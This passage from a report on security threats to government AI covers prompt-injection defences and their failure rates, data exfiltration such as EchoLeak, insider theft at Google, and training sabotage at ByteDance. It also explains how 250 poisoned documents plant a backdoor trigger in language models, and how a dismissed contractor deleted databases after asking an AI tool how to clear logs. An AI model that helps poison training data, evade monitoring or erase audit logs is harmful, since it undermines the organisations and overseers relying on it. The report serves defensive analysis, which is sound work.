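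Defences outside the model look more promising, especially those that restrict what an agent can do. *AutoDojo* (2026) compared ten defences against fixed attacks and against attacks adapted to each defence. Five stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, but only one of those five, Progent, withstood the adapted ones. Progent checks each action an agent proposes against a set of permissions that the model cannot override. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent separately. Attacks on an unprotected agent succeeded 58% of the time in workplace chat and 19% of the time in banking tasks. With Progent, the average success rate across applications was 4.2% for standard attacks and 2.6% for adapted ones. All the adapted attacks followed one handwritten template, so a more persistent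 attacker might do better.

Ordinary software can also check a model's answer before it reaches the user. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from nine systems with different defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter on the output let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. A filter can easily recognise a known password, but it would have more trouble with a confidential report that the model has paraphrased. EchoLeak got past Copilot's link filter, which also checked the output.

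### What a safer assistant gives up

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three things that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them blocks this kind of theft but also takes away something users want.

An assistant that never reads outside email would have been safe from the EchoLeak message, but it also could not tell a benefits officer what a claimant wrote last week. If it reads outside email but has no access to internal files, it can summarise the claimant's letter but cannot compare it with the case record. Blocking every route for sending data out, in the extreme case by keeping the model off the internet, leaves both sources available but prevents the assistant from replying to the claimant. It also doesn't stop an injected instruction from altering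 or deleting records inside the organisation.

Requiring staff to approve an assistant's actions keeps all its functions but takes time. Suppose an agency has 300 staff whose assistants each take 40 actions a day, and checking one action takes 15 seconds. Approving everything takes each person ten minutes a day, or 50 hours across the agency. At $50 an hour and 250 working days a year, that comes to $625,000 a year. If each person approves only the four actions a day that send something outside the agency, the annual cost falls to $62,500. Staff may even catch more attacks this way, because people who approve 40 requests a day are likely to stop reading them. Neither rule would necessarily have caught EchoLeak, since few designers would think to require approval before an assistant displays an image.

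For most public bodies, the best starting point is probably to use two assistants, one that reads letters from the public but has no access to confidential files, and another that searches those files but reads no outside mail. Staff then have to transfer some information between the two by hand, which is slow but gives them a chance to notice an odd request.

### The US House bans Copilot, then adopts it

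In June 2023 the US House of Representatives banned the free version of ChatGPT and allowed staff limited use of the paid one, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). In March 2024 its Chief Administrative Officer, Catherine Szpindor, barred staff from using Microsoft Copilot. The House's Office of Cybersecurity considered it a risk "due to the threat of leaking House data to non-House approved cloud services", according to Reuters' *US Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot, Axios reports* (2024). Szpindor said the House would remove and block the program on all its Windows devices, Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Copilot Use Banned in House Amid AI Data Concerns* (2024) reported. The ban covered the commercial version, while a government version was still under review, according to The Decoder's *US House of Representatives bans Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot for congressional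 staffers*.

The House reversed course about eighteen months later. In September 2025 Speaker Mike Johnson announced that staff would get Copilot, according to FedScoop's *House staffers will have access to Microsoft Copilot this fall* (2025). The chatbot would come with "heightened legal and data protections", according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025). A limited number of staff in each office would also get Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can connect to their email and files. The House planned to offer up to 6,000 licences for a year. Its technical staff had started testing in June, a month after Microsoft finished fixing EchoLeak.

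The stated reason for the ban was concern about where House data would go, which a different version of the product with a stricter contract could address. That change would not have stopped EchoLeak, which took data from inside the service that customers had trusted to hold it. The ban probably protected the House from that flaw anyway, since its staff did not start testing the email-connected version until after the fix.

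It is hard to tell whether the ban was excessive security, because the House has not published an estimate of how much time Copilot would have saved staff. If each of 6,000 users had saved ten minutes a week, staff would have lost about 1,000 hours a week to the delay. The staged return limits how many mailboxes a new flaw could expose and lets the House measure the time saved before it buys more licences.

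## Espionage by an insider: the theft of Google's AI trade secrets

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the data centres where Google trains and runs its AI models. The jury also found him guilty of economic espionage for China's benefit, but the judge threw out those counts in August. Ding did not attack an AI system, and the trade secrets in the charges did not include model weights. Although the victim was a company, the case matters to governments because those that rent computing power or AI models from Google and similar suppliers also depend on the suppliers' engineers.

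### What Ding could reach and what he copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he developed software that helped graphics processing units (GPUs), chips widely used to train AI models, work efficiently. Google therefore let him read confidential documents about the hardware, the software that manages it and the AI models it supports. It limited the most sensitive documents to staff whose jobs related to them, including Ding.

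He began copying Google's files on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He pasted their contents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. According to TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*, the Justice Department alleged that this evaded Google's data loss prevention system, which monitors data leaving the network. Such systems often recognise a document by its label or by comparing it with a stored original, and pasting the text into a new file can get past either check.

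The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleged the theft of more than 500 files, and the 2025 version alleged more than 1,000. The trial evidence covered over 2,000 pages, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. A competitor could save years of design work with such documents, but would still have to manufacture the chips and write the code.

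Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, offered Ding the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 Ding had founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, to develop software for managing AI data centres. He did not tell Google about the job offer or his company.

### The controls Google had and the signals it missed

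Google had most of the ordinary controls. Staff needed a badge to enter buildings and a second proof of identity to log in, and the network accepted only devices it recognised. Google logged transfers to online storage and automatically limited network access for staff travelling to China. It also compared badge records with login locations to alert security staff if someone's badge opened a door in one place while their account was in use in another. Employees signed a confidentiality agreement and promised not to take outside work that conflicted with Google's business. This list comes from the Department of Justice, which had to show that Google took reasonable steps to protect its secrets, so it probably presents the controls favourably.

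The uploads were the clearest warning sign. Google logged this kind of activity, but it found the uploads of 2022 and 2023 only when it searched Ding's history on about 29 December 2023, 19 months after the first one. From October 2022, Ding had also spent almost five months in China, where he met investors on Rongshu's behalf. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Ding had advertised Google's software to potential investors more blatantly than in other cases. But few employers could monitor every investor meeting abroad.

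Google's best chance to catch Ding came in December 2023. On the 2nd, while in China again, he uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. On the 8th, he told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. On the 4th, 6th and 8th, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at his US office to make it look as if he was there. If Ding logged in from a Chinese address on any of those days, the location check should have raised an alert, but the indictment does not mention one.

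As far as the indictment shows, Google did not search Ding's earlier transfers after this interview. He still had the files from the previous year and, according to the trial evidence, downloaded them to his own computer after signing the statement, less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December. He had also booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. Google cut off his access on about 29 December, when it learned that he had presented Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing. It took back his laptop on 4 January, and the FBI searched his home two days later.

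Google therefore had the records it needed three weeks before it searched them. An investigator could probably have checked one employee's past uploads in a few hours, without new equipment. Suspending Ding's access on 8 December would also have been easy, though a company that did this after every suspicious upload would sometimes keep an honest engineer from working for several days.

### The verdict, the sentence and the appeals

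Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft. In 2025 they raised this to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. His lawyers argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets and that the case treated violations of Google's employee rules as crimes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). After an 11-day trial, the jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

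To convict Ding of espionage, prosecutors had to prove he knew or intended that the theft would benefit China's government. Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled that they did not have to prove a foreign government sponsored or coordinated it, as Courthouse News reported. In June 2026, Chhabria refused to order an acquittal or a new trial but left the question of Ding's intent for later, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). In August, he overturned the espionage convictions for insufficient evidence of intent but upheld the theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

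Timing seems to have mattered, since Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the judge as limiting the question to May 2022 to April 2023, when Ding took the files. Much of the indictment's evidence of intent is from later. Ding circulated slides citing Chinese AI policy in November 2023 and applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai that December. The slides and application show what he hoped to do with the technology by then, but are weaker evidence of why he took it.

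On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and two years of supervised release. He also ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reported that the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months did not reflect how serious the theft was. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, according to the Vietnamese site Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*.

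The Justice Department has appealed to have the espionage counts restored, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding has appealed his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three companies linked to it. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, but the indictment describes a signed agreement that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in return for capital.

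Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his August ruling. At the sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort". The earlier description should worry security staff more, because a careful thief would have been harder to catch.

Insiders have also stolen from companies that supply governments directly. Between 2022 and 2025 Peter Williams, an Australian employee of a US defence contractor, stole eight of its techniques for exploiting unpatched software flaws, according to the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). That case did not involve AI. A government customer usually cannot read a supplier's logs or question the supplier's staff, so it has to rely on contract terms and audits. Some insiders destroy systems instead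 of copying from them, which calls for other precautions, such as backups.

### RAND's five security levels

Precautions against someone like Ding cost a company much less than keeping out a powerful state would. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the US research organisation RAND, distinguishes between such attackers with five security levels (SLs), each defined by the strongest attacker it should probably stop.

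| Level | Attacker it should probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organisations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
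| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

Ding worked alone, and no court ruling now in force finds that he acted for a government, so he is the kind of attacker SL3 should stop. To reach SL3, a developer would keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access to them and run a programme for detecting insider threats.

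These measures work better for weights than for the documents Ding took, because many researchers can work with a model through a restricted program that never shows them the weights, but an engineer has to read a design document to use it. A company can limit who reads each document, as Google did, but Ding was authorised to read the ones he took.

SL5 requires much more. Staff would train and study models on completely isolated networks, with physical limits on how fast data could leave. The developer would also need hardware that runs the model without letting anyone extract the weights. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

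Developers have since treated the highest level as a distant goal. In February 2025 Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, published a new version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which recommended security at roughly SL2 to SL4, depending on which dangerous abilities a model has. A year later Anthropic, citing RAND's assessment, gave SL5 as an example of protection that one company may be unable to achieve alone. Neither company estimated what SL5 would cost.

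### Which insiders Anthropic's standard covered

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a security standard from the company's own scale that differs from RAND's SL3. The standard was meant to protect the model's weights from most attackers, including criminal groups and many of the company's employees. Shortly before the release, Anthropic revised its policy to exclude "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. The standard also excluded the most capable state attackers.

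An engineer like Ding, who worked on the software that runs the models, would probably have been in the excluded group. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Anthropic had lowered the requirement just before having to meet it, and thought the exclusion might cover a large share of the staff. Anthropic considered the change minor. Outsiders cannot tell who was right without knowing how many employees had this access.

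Anthropic still applied controls to the excluded employees. It required a second person to authorise access to the weights, allowed only approved programs on staff computers and began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. The exclusion meant that the company did not claim these measures would stop a determined employee who already had access. That was more honest than claiming a protection it could not demonstrate, but it left out the people best placed to steal a model.

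In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which relies on published safety plans and risk reports. One goal in the plans is to keep central records of important development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders, both people and AI systems. If this works, it would address the failure in the Ding case, where Google had logs but did not search them in time. Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A weakness in its protection against insiders would therefore not necessarily stop it from training a more capable model.

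### What the strictest measures cost

When Google DeepMind introduced its framework in 2024, it acknowledged that stronger security might slow innovation but gave no figure. No developer seems to have published data on how much research time these measures take up or how much they hinder hiring or repair, so the calculations here use invented numbers.

The amount of staff time two-person approval takes depends on how often staff need it. Suppose 500 researchers each make four requests a day to use a model's weights, and a colleague spends five minutes checking each one. The checks take 167 hours a day, the full working time of about 21 people, and the researchers also lose time waiting. If the company requires approval only for copying weights to another system, and staff do that 20 times a day, the checks take less than two hours a day.

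The rule can also delay repairs. If a server fails at night and the engineer on duty has to wait an hour for a second person, a one-hour repair takes two hours. If the server fails once every 500 running hours, an hour's wait each time lowers its availability from 99.8% to 99.6%. The second person also may not check anything. Ding's colleague scanned Ding's badge because he asked, and a friendly colleague might approve a transfer just as easily.

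An isolated network would have blocked uploads like Ding's if the documents had been kept only on that network. But researchers use public software and test their work on outside computers, so they would have to carry files across the boundary and wait for someone to inspect them. Outside suppliers could not repair equipment remotely. A government laboratory that holds model weights for secret work may accept these delays because its staff already work on separate networks. The delays would be much harder for a company that updates its products every week.

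Limiting outgoing data makes model weights harder to steal because the files are so large. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, a thief can copy them in about 13 minutes over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. If the company limits outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, copying takes about 93 days, which gives security staff much longer to notice. The limit is useless against a theft like Ding's. If his files had totalled 100 megabytes, he could have copied them in about 13 minutes even at the slower speed. A strict limit would also hinder researchers who need to move large datasets or publish a model, so the company would have to maintain and guard a faster route for them.

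Vetting before hiring would probably not have stopped Ding, because he had worked at Google for three years before he began copying files. Repeated checks could have uncovered his outside jobs, but they intrude on employees' lives and raise false suspicions. A check that wrongly flags 1% of honest people would flag about 50 in a company of 5,000, even if the company had only one thief. A rule against hiring Chinese citizens would have kept Ding out, but it would also have excluded every honest Chinese engineer, in a field that recruits worldwide, and it would not have stopped Williams.

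### Whether the costs are worth paying

The argument for strict security is strongest for model weights. A company cannot take back a stolen copy, and the thief can remove the safeguards and run the model without supervision. If the model can help someone attack a power grid or make a weapon, much of the harm would fall on people who had no say in how the company protected it. The threat of prison may not deter a thief who plans to leave the country, as Ding apparently did. Isolated networks and special hardware take years to build, so a company that waits until its models are dangerous will start too late.

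But a company pays for security every year, while the theft may never happen. If strict rules slow a careful developer, a less careful one may take the lead, leaving the most dangerous model less well protected. Researchers who study a model's safety also need access to its weights, and some of the best may leave for a laboratory with fewer restrictions. Engineers can take much of what they know to a new employer without copying a file. Stolen weights also lose value as newer models appear, especially once anyone can download a comparable model.

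Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on research and the strictest security measures waste 5% of it, or $50 million. If those measures lower the yearly chance of a theft from 4% to 1%, they are worthwhile only when a theft would cost more than about $1.7 billion. The theft of design documents like those Ding took seems unlikely to cost that much, since a rival would still need the chips and the engineers. If someone stole the weights of a model that could help to disable a power grid, the loss to the public could be far greater, but the developer would bear only part of it. A government that wants the strictest measures should therefore expect to pay for some of them and should limit them to the few models that need them.

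Most developers should start with the measures that slow research least. They can block or promptly review uploads to personal accounts, search an employee's past transfers whenever they find a suspicious one, and require a second person's approval for bulk copies of weights. They could also try stricter rules in some research teams for three months and compare those teams' delays with the others'.

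## Sabotage by insiders: ByteDance's training runs and 96 US government databases

Linwei Ding copied Google's documents but left its systems running. Other insiders damage the systems they can reach, and controls that monitor outgoing data do little to stop them. In 2024 an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, interfered with the training of its AI models. In February 2025 an engineer at a US government contractor deleted about 96 government databases in the hour after the company dismissed him. Neither sabotaged an AI system in government or critical infrastructure. ByteDance is a private company, and the engineer used AI only to consult a chatbot.

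### What ByteDance confirmed and what it disputed

In October 2024 ByteDance said an intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team, according to Futurism. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had dismissed the intern in August and informed the intern's university. ByteDance said the interference had not affected its commercial projects, online business or large language models.

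According to the South China Morning Post, social media posts claimed that the intern had disrupted training on more than 8,000 GPUs and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance responded that these claims were "seriously exaggerated", apparently without giving figures of its own.

ByteDance then sued the former intern for US$1.1 million, according to the South China Morning Post. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that sum would pay for 8,000 GPUs for less than three days. The claim could therefore reflect either a short disruption of a large cluster or a long disruption of a small one. The actual loss may also differ from the claim, since a company may sue for more than it lost, or for less if the defendant could never pay.

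A court in Beijing's Haidian district accepted the case, Marketing-Interactive reported. Mo and Goh (2024) cite a Chinese report of an internal ByteDance memo alleging that the intern had manipulated code and made unauthorised changes. According to a disciplinary notice, the intern acted out of resentment at how the team handled resources. People Matters' *ByteDance sues intern for $1M over AI sabotage* lists further allegations, including that the intern altered colleagues' model weights, attended meetings held to find the fault and used what they heard there to refine the sabotage. The intern repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the company's investigation. No judgment appears to have been reported, so the evidence of sabotage is still ByteDance's own statement, and the details of the method are allegations.

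### Why sabotage of training resembles a fault

To train a model, a program takes a batch of examples, measures the error in the model's predictions and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this many thousands of times, often on hundreds or thousands of chips at once. It regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so training can resume after a crash.

Training runs can go wrong in the same ways with or without sabotage. A chip fails, the error suddenly jumps, or the finished model is slightly worse than expected. Changing one setting can make the weights change ten times too fast, whether a programmer mistypes it or a saboteur edits it deliberately. A small drop in quality may also be due to chance, because training usually starts from random weights and shuffles the examples, so results vary from run to run.

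Suppose a run uses 1,000 GPUs, and each one fails on average once in five years. A GPU failure will stop the run about every 44 hours, or nearly four times a week. If a saboteur adds one stop a week, the engineers will see about five instead of four. But if the failures are independent, about a third of weeks without sabotage will also have five or more stops.

Engineers can test for tampering by repeating the training from an early checkpoint with reviewed code on other machines. If the problem disappears, the original code or machines caused it, but the test does not show whether anyone did so deliberately. At $2 an hour per GPU, a one-day repeat on 1,000 GPUs costs $48,000. A saboteur who attends the team's meetings would know when the test was running and could wait until it was over.

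Sabotage causes more failures, and it also lengthens repairs because a saboteur can bring back a fixed bug in another form. The most useful evidence is probably a record of who changed which file and when, kept where the team cannot edit it. When unexplained faults keep recurring, someone from outside the team should read that record, because the person responsible may be on the team.

### The 250-document poisoning study

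A saboteur could also alter the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many documents an attacker would need to poison a model. Anthropic carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

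The researchers trained language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They gave larger models more text, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. In the main experiment they mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. They wanted to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains the trigger. In this case the model was supposed to produce nonsense after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

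About 250 documents were enough at every size, while 100 did not work reliably. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data. At 0.1%, for example, an attacker would need 10,000 poisoned documents in a dataset of 10 million, and 200,000 in a dataset 20 times larger. Souly and colleagues found that roughly the same number worked in small and large datasets. One likely reason is that the trigger almost never occurs in clean text, so adding more clean text does little to contradict what the model learned from the poisoned documents.

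The result does not show that 250 documents could make a deployed model do harm. Nonsense is easy to notice and mostly harmless, and a model may need many more examples to learn something like writing subtly insecure code. Released models also go through further training and testing, which might remove a backdoor, and many are much larger than 13 billion parameters. The study also found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model. That backdoor made models comply with harmful requests, which is closer to a real danger, but the researchers chose the fine-tuning data themselves.

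An outside attacker would have to publish the documents, hope a developer collected them and get them past the developer's filters. An insider who can write to the final dataset avoids these steps. A government department that fine-tunes a model on its own case files could be exposed in the same way, since one clerk might be able to add 250 files over a few months.

Reading samples of the data is a poor defence. If an inspector reads 10,000 documents chosen at random from a dataset of 100 million, the chance of coming across even one of the 250 is about 2.5%.

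### How convicted hackers got jobs at a government contractor

Opexus, a company in Washington, supplies software to more than 45 US federal agencies and stores data for some of them. One of its products handles the public's requests for government records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and another manages audits and investigations. Opexus hired Muneeb Akhter as an engineer in October 2023 and his twin brother, Sohaib, in March 2024.

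Both brothers had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to break into government computers, and both had gone to prison. Opexus hired them more than eight years after their pleas. The company said its background checks covered seven years, according to CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*, which pointed out that anyone could have found the convictions by searching for either name online.

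The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, discovered the convictions when Opexus wanted Sohaib to work with FDIC investigators. It warned Opexus that the brothers were an insider threat, according to Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), a reprinted Bloomberg report. The FDIC's stricter check worked, and the databases were not destroyed until Opexus acted on the warning.

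Opexus has since extended its standard background check to ten years. A ten-year check would have revealed the Akhters' convictions, but it would miss an eleven-year-old conviction. A lifetime ban on people with convictions would close that gap but also exclude many who no longer pose any risk. Reserving the deepest checks for staff who can delete or copy a customer's records would be fairer.

The brothers had apparently abused their access before they were fired. On 1 February 2025, Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of a person who had complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workplace discrimination. Sohaib looked it up in a database, and someone then used it to open that person's email, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. A well-designed system stores passwords only in scrambled form, so employees cannot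 look them up.

### Ninety-six databases in 56 minutes

Opexus dismissed both brothers in an online meeting on 18 February 2025. Most of the times in this table come from the Department of Justice's indictment, and the first entry comes from a recording of the brothers' conversation.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Ten minutes before the meeting | Muneeb connects to the company's network |
| 4:50 pm | Opexus dismisses the brothers and disables Sohaib's network connection and Windows account |
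| 4:55 pm | Sohaib tries to get in and fails, while Muneeb is still connected |
| 4:56 pm | Muneeb locks other users out of a government database and deletes it |
| 4:58 pm | He deletes a Department of Homeland Security database that was in live use |
| 4:59 pm | He asks an AI tool how to clear the logs after deleting databases |
| 5:52 pm | The deletions end, with about 96 databases gone |
| 6:22 to 6:28 pm | He copies about 1,805 EEOC files to a USB drive |

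That is an average of one database every 35 seconds. However, Mandiant, which investigated the breach, counted only slightly more than 30 deleted databases. The Justice Department said when announcing Sohaib's conviction that the deletions took several hours, but the indictment gives more precise times.

The recording exists because the brothers, who lived together, stayed in the meeting after the human resources representative left. Neowin's *Microsoft Teams becomes key witness in government database wipe crime* reproduces a transcript published by Ars Technica. In the transcript, Sohaib asks how his brother still has access and guesses that the connection might last another six hours.

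Opexus admitted that it had mishandled the dismissals. An internal review found that the brothers had kept administrative access while they were being fired, although the indictment shows that the company had already shut Sohaib out. The company may have forgotten to disable Muneeb's account, as Sims reported in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired*. It may also have overlooked the connection he had opened before the meeting. On many systems, disabling an account prevents new logins but doesn't end open sessions, so an employer has to end those as well.

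According to the indictment, the brothers asked an AI tool for database commands they did not know. This helped them somewhat, but Muneeb already had the access to delete everything, and an ordinary manual explains how to clear a log. The questions also became evidence against him. The case therefore shows little about the dangers of AI, but it is relevant because organisations keep training data and model checkpoints on servers that an administrator can wipe just as quickly.

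### What the agencies lost

The deletions put both of Opexus's main government products out of service and permanently destroyed some data, according to the company's investigation. Several agencies said they had lost every FOIA request filed in the four days starting on 14 February. At the Export-Import Bank, the outage affected all requests submitted between 18 February and 18 March. If the bank's system was unusable for all 28 days, its availability for the year was about 92%. That figure does not reflect the permanent loss of requests, which people would have had to file again.

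Daily backups should have limited the loss to about one day of data, but the actual loss was larger. In the recording, the brothers agree that Opexus makes daily backups, and Muneeb expects the company to recover from the previous day's copy. But 14 February was the Friday before a holiday weekend, so the backups may not have run until the following Tuesday. Sohaib also says in the recording that his brother is "cleaning out their database backups", so Muneeb may have deleted the most recent copies. It isn't publicly known which of these happened.

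Opexus said it had helped its customers restore data. A year after the deletions, the chairman of the Senate's health and labour committee was still asking the company in a letter whether it had recovered the databases (Senate HELP Committee, 2026).

Opexus also told customers it had no evidence that the brothers had taken sensitive customer information, although Mandiant found that Muneeb's account had copied the 1,805 files. One affected agency noticed the contradiction when it compared Opexus's statement with Mandiant's findings. An agency that relied only on Opexus's emails would not have known about the files.

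### The conviction, the guilty plea and conflicting reports

Police arrested the brothers in December 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), both signed plea agreements on 15 April 2026. The judge accepted Muneeb's guilty plea. Sohaib then went through most of the same hearing, but answered "no" when the judge asked whether he was pleading guilty by his own choice, and withdrew. He later represented himself, and the judge let prosecutors use the statement of facts he had signed.

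On 7 May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of firearms. He faces up to 21 years in prison.

The U.S. Department of Justice's official case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, states that Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. Gadget Review's *Former Federal Contractor Wiped 96 Government Databases in Revenge Attack* reported after the verdict that he was awaiting trial, which appears to be wrong. Sims reported that Muneeb had been sending handwritten letters from prison to try to withdraw the plea, but the case page does not mention the court allowing this.

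The court originally planned to sentence Sohaib on 9 September. By 10 July, the case page listed the next hearing as a sentencing on 16 December 2026, so the court had probably postponed the September date. The listing didn't include the brother's name. No sentence appears to have been reported for either of them.

### Controls that stop a saboteur and delay a repair

Every restriction on an insider also applies to the engineer who has to repair a system at night. Suppose a government records system fails once every 1,000 hours and an engineer working alone needs two hours to repair it. The system is available 99.8% of the time and is down for about 17.5 hours a year.

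Revoking the brothers' access immediately would have been the easiest way to prevent the deletions. US employers often disable accounts before staff learn that they have lost their jobs, according to Ars Technica's *Twin brothers wipe 96 gov't databases minutes after being fired* (2026), which acknowledges that this is neither generous nor humane. North American power grid operators have a legal deadline for revoking access, but Muneeb needed less than an hour to delete the databases. An employer also has to change any password that the dismissed person shared with colleagues. After the dismissal, Sohaib emailed dozens of federal employees claiming that everyone at Opexus used the same username and password for the databases. If that was true, disabling the brothers' personal accounts would not have been enough.

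Revocation rarely affects the engineer on duty, but an automatic rule can lock out the wrong person, such as a contractor whose renewal nobody has recorded. If this happens in one repair out of 50 and it takes six hours to find someone who can restore access, the average delay is about seven minutes per repair, or roughly an hour a year. In practice, that means one six-hour delay about every six years. The organisation can avoid most of that delay by keeping a sealed emergency account that alerts a manager whenever someone uses it, but it then has to change the password whenever someone who knows it leaves.

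Requiring a second person to approve destructive commands would also have stopped Muneeb, unless that person was working with him. But engineers sometimes have to delete a damaged database before restoring a good copy. If one repair in four needs approval and it takes 40 minutes to wake a colleague, the rule adds about an hour and a half of downtime a year.

Limiting the number of deletions would cause less delay. If each engineer could delete only one database an hour without approval, Muneeb would have deleted one instead of 96, and most night repairs would go ahead as before. The system could also hide a deleted database for a week before erasing it, which would let the engineer continue immediately but take extra storage. Either measure has to run on a system that the engineers do not administer, or a saboteur could switch it off.

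Signed records of training data would help protect AI training, though they would not have helped Opexus. A program calculates a short fingerprint of each file, which changes if anyone alters the file. The person who approves the dataset signs the list of fingerprints with a secret key, and the training program checks every file against the list before it starts. This would catch an insider who added 250 documents after approval, but not an insider who holds the key or documents that were already poisoned when the developer collected them. If the allegations against ByteDance's intern are true, the company would also have needed signatures on its code and checkpoints.

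If a disk error damages a training file at night, the check stops the run before the model learns from bad data. The engineer can restore the last signed copy without asking anyone. But if the signed file contains a faulty record that crashes the program, she has to correct it and get a new signature. Waiting six hours until morning would leave 1,000 GPUs idle and cost $12,000, so a developer with expensive hardware may prefer to keep a second signer on call.

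Backups limit the damage when other controls fail, as long as the insider cannot delete them. An organisation can keep them in a separate account, run by people who do not administer the live databases, on storage that blocks deletion for 30 days. If 96 databases of 500 gigabytes each change by 2% a day, one full copy and 29 days of changes take up about 76 terabytes, which costs about $1,500 a month at an assumed $20 per terabyte a month. The lock also prevents the organisation from immediately erasing a record that a court orders it to destroy. If a saboteur quietly alters records for more than 30 days, the clean copies may already have been deleted.

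The engineer on duty should be able to restore from these backups but not delete them. At one gigabyte per second, she could restore one database in about eight minutes and all 96 in just over 13 hours. Requiring another team's permission to read a backup would make it harder for a thief to copy, but any night repair that needed a backup would have to wait for that team. Where losing records would be worse than leaking them, it is better to let her read the backups without that permission and log each use. Most agencies should set up protected backups before the other controls, because backups also help after a mistaken command, a software fault or a fire.

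## Equipment failure: the fire at South Korea's government data centre

On the evening of 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a computer room of the National Information Resources Service (NIRS) in Daejeon, South Korea. NIRS runs servers for the country's government departments. All 709 government systems in the building stopped, and the fire destroyed a shared drive that held civil servants' working files and had no backup elsewhere. There was no attacker, and published accounts do not name any AI service among the systems that stopped. The fire is not evidence about AI models, but it is relevant here because government AI needs the same electricity, cooling and storage as other software.

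### A safety measure that went wrong

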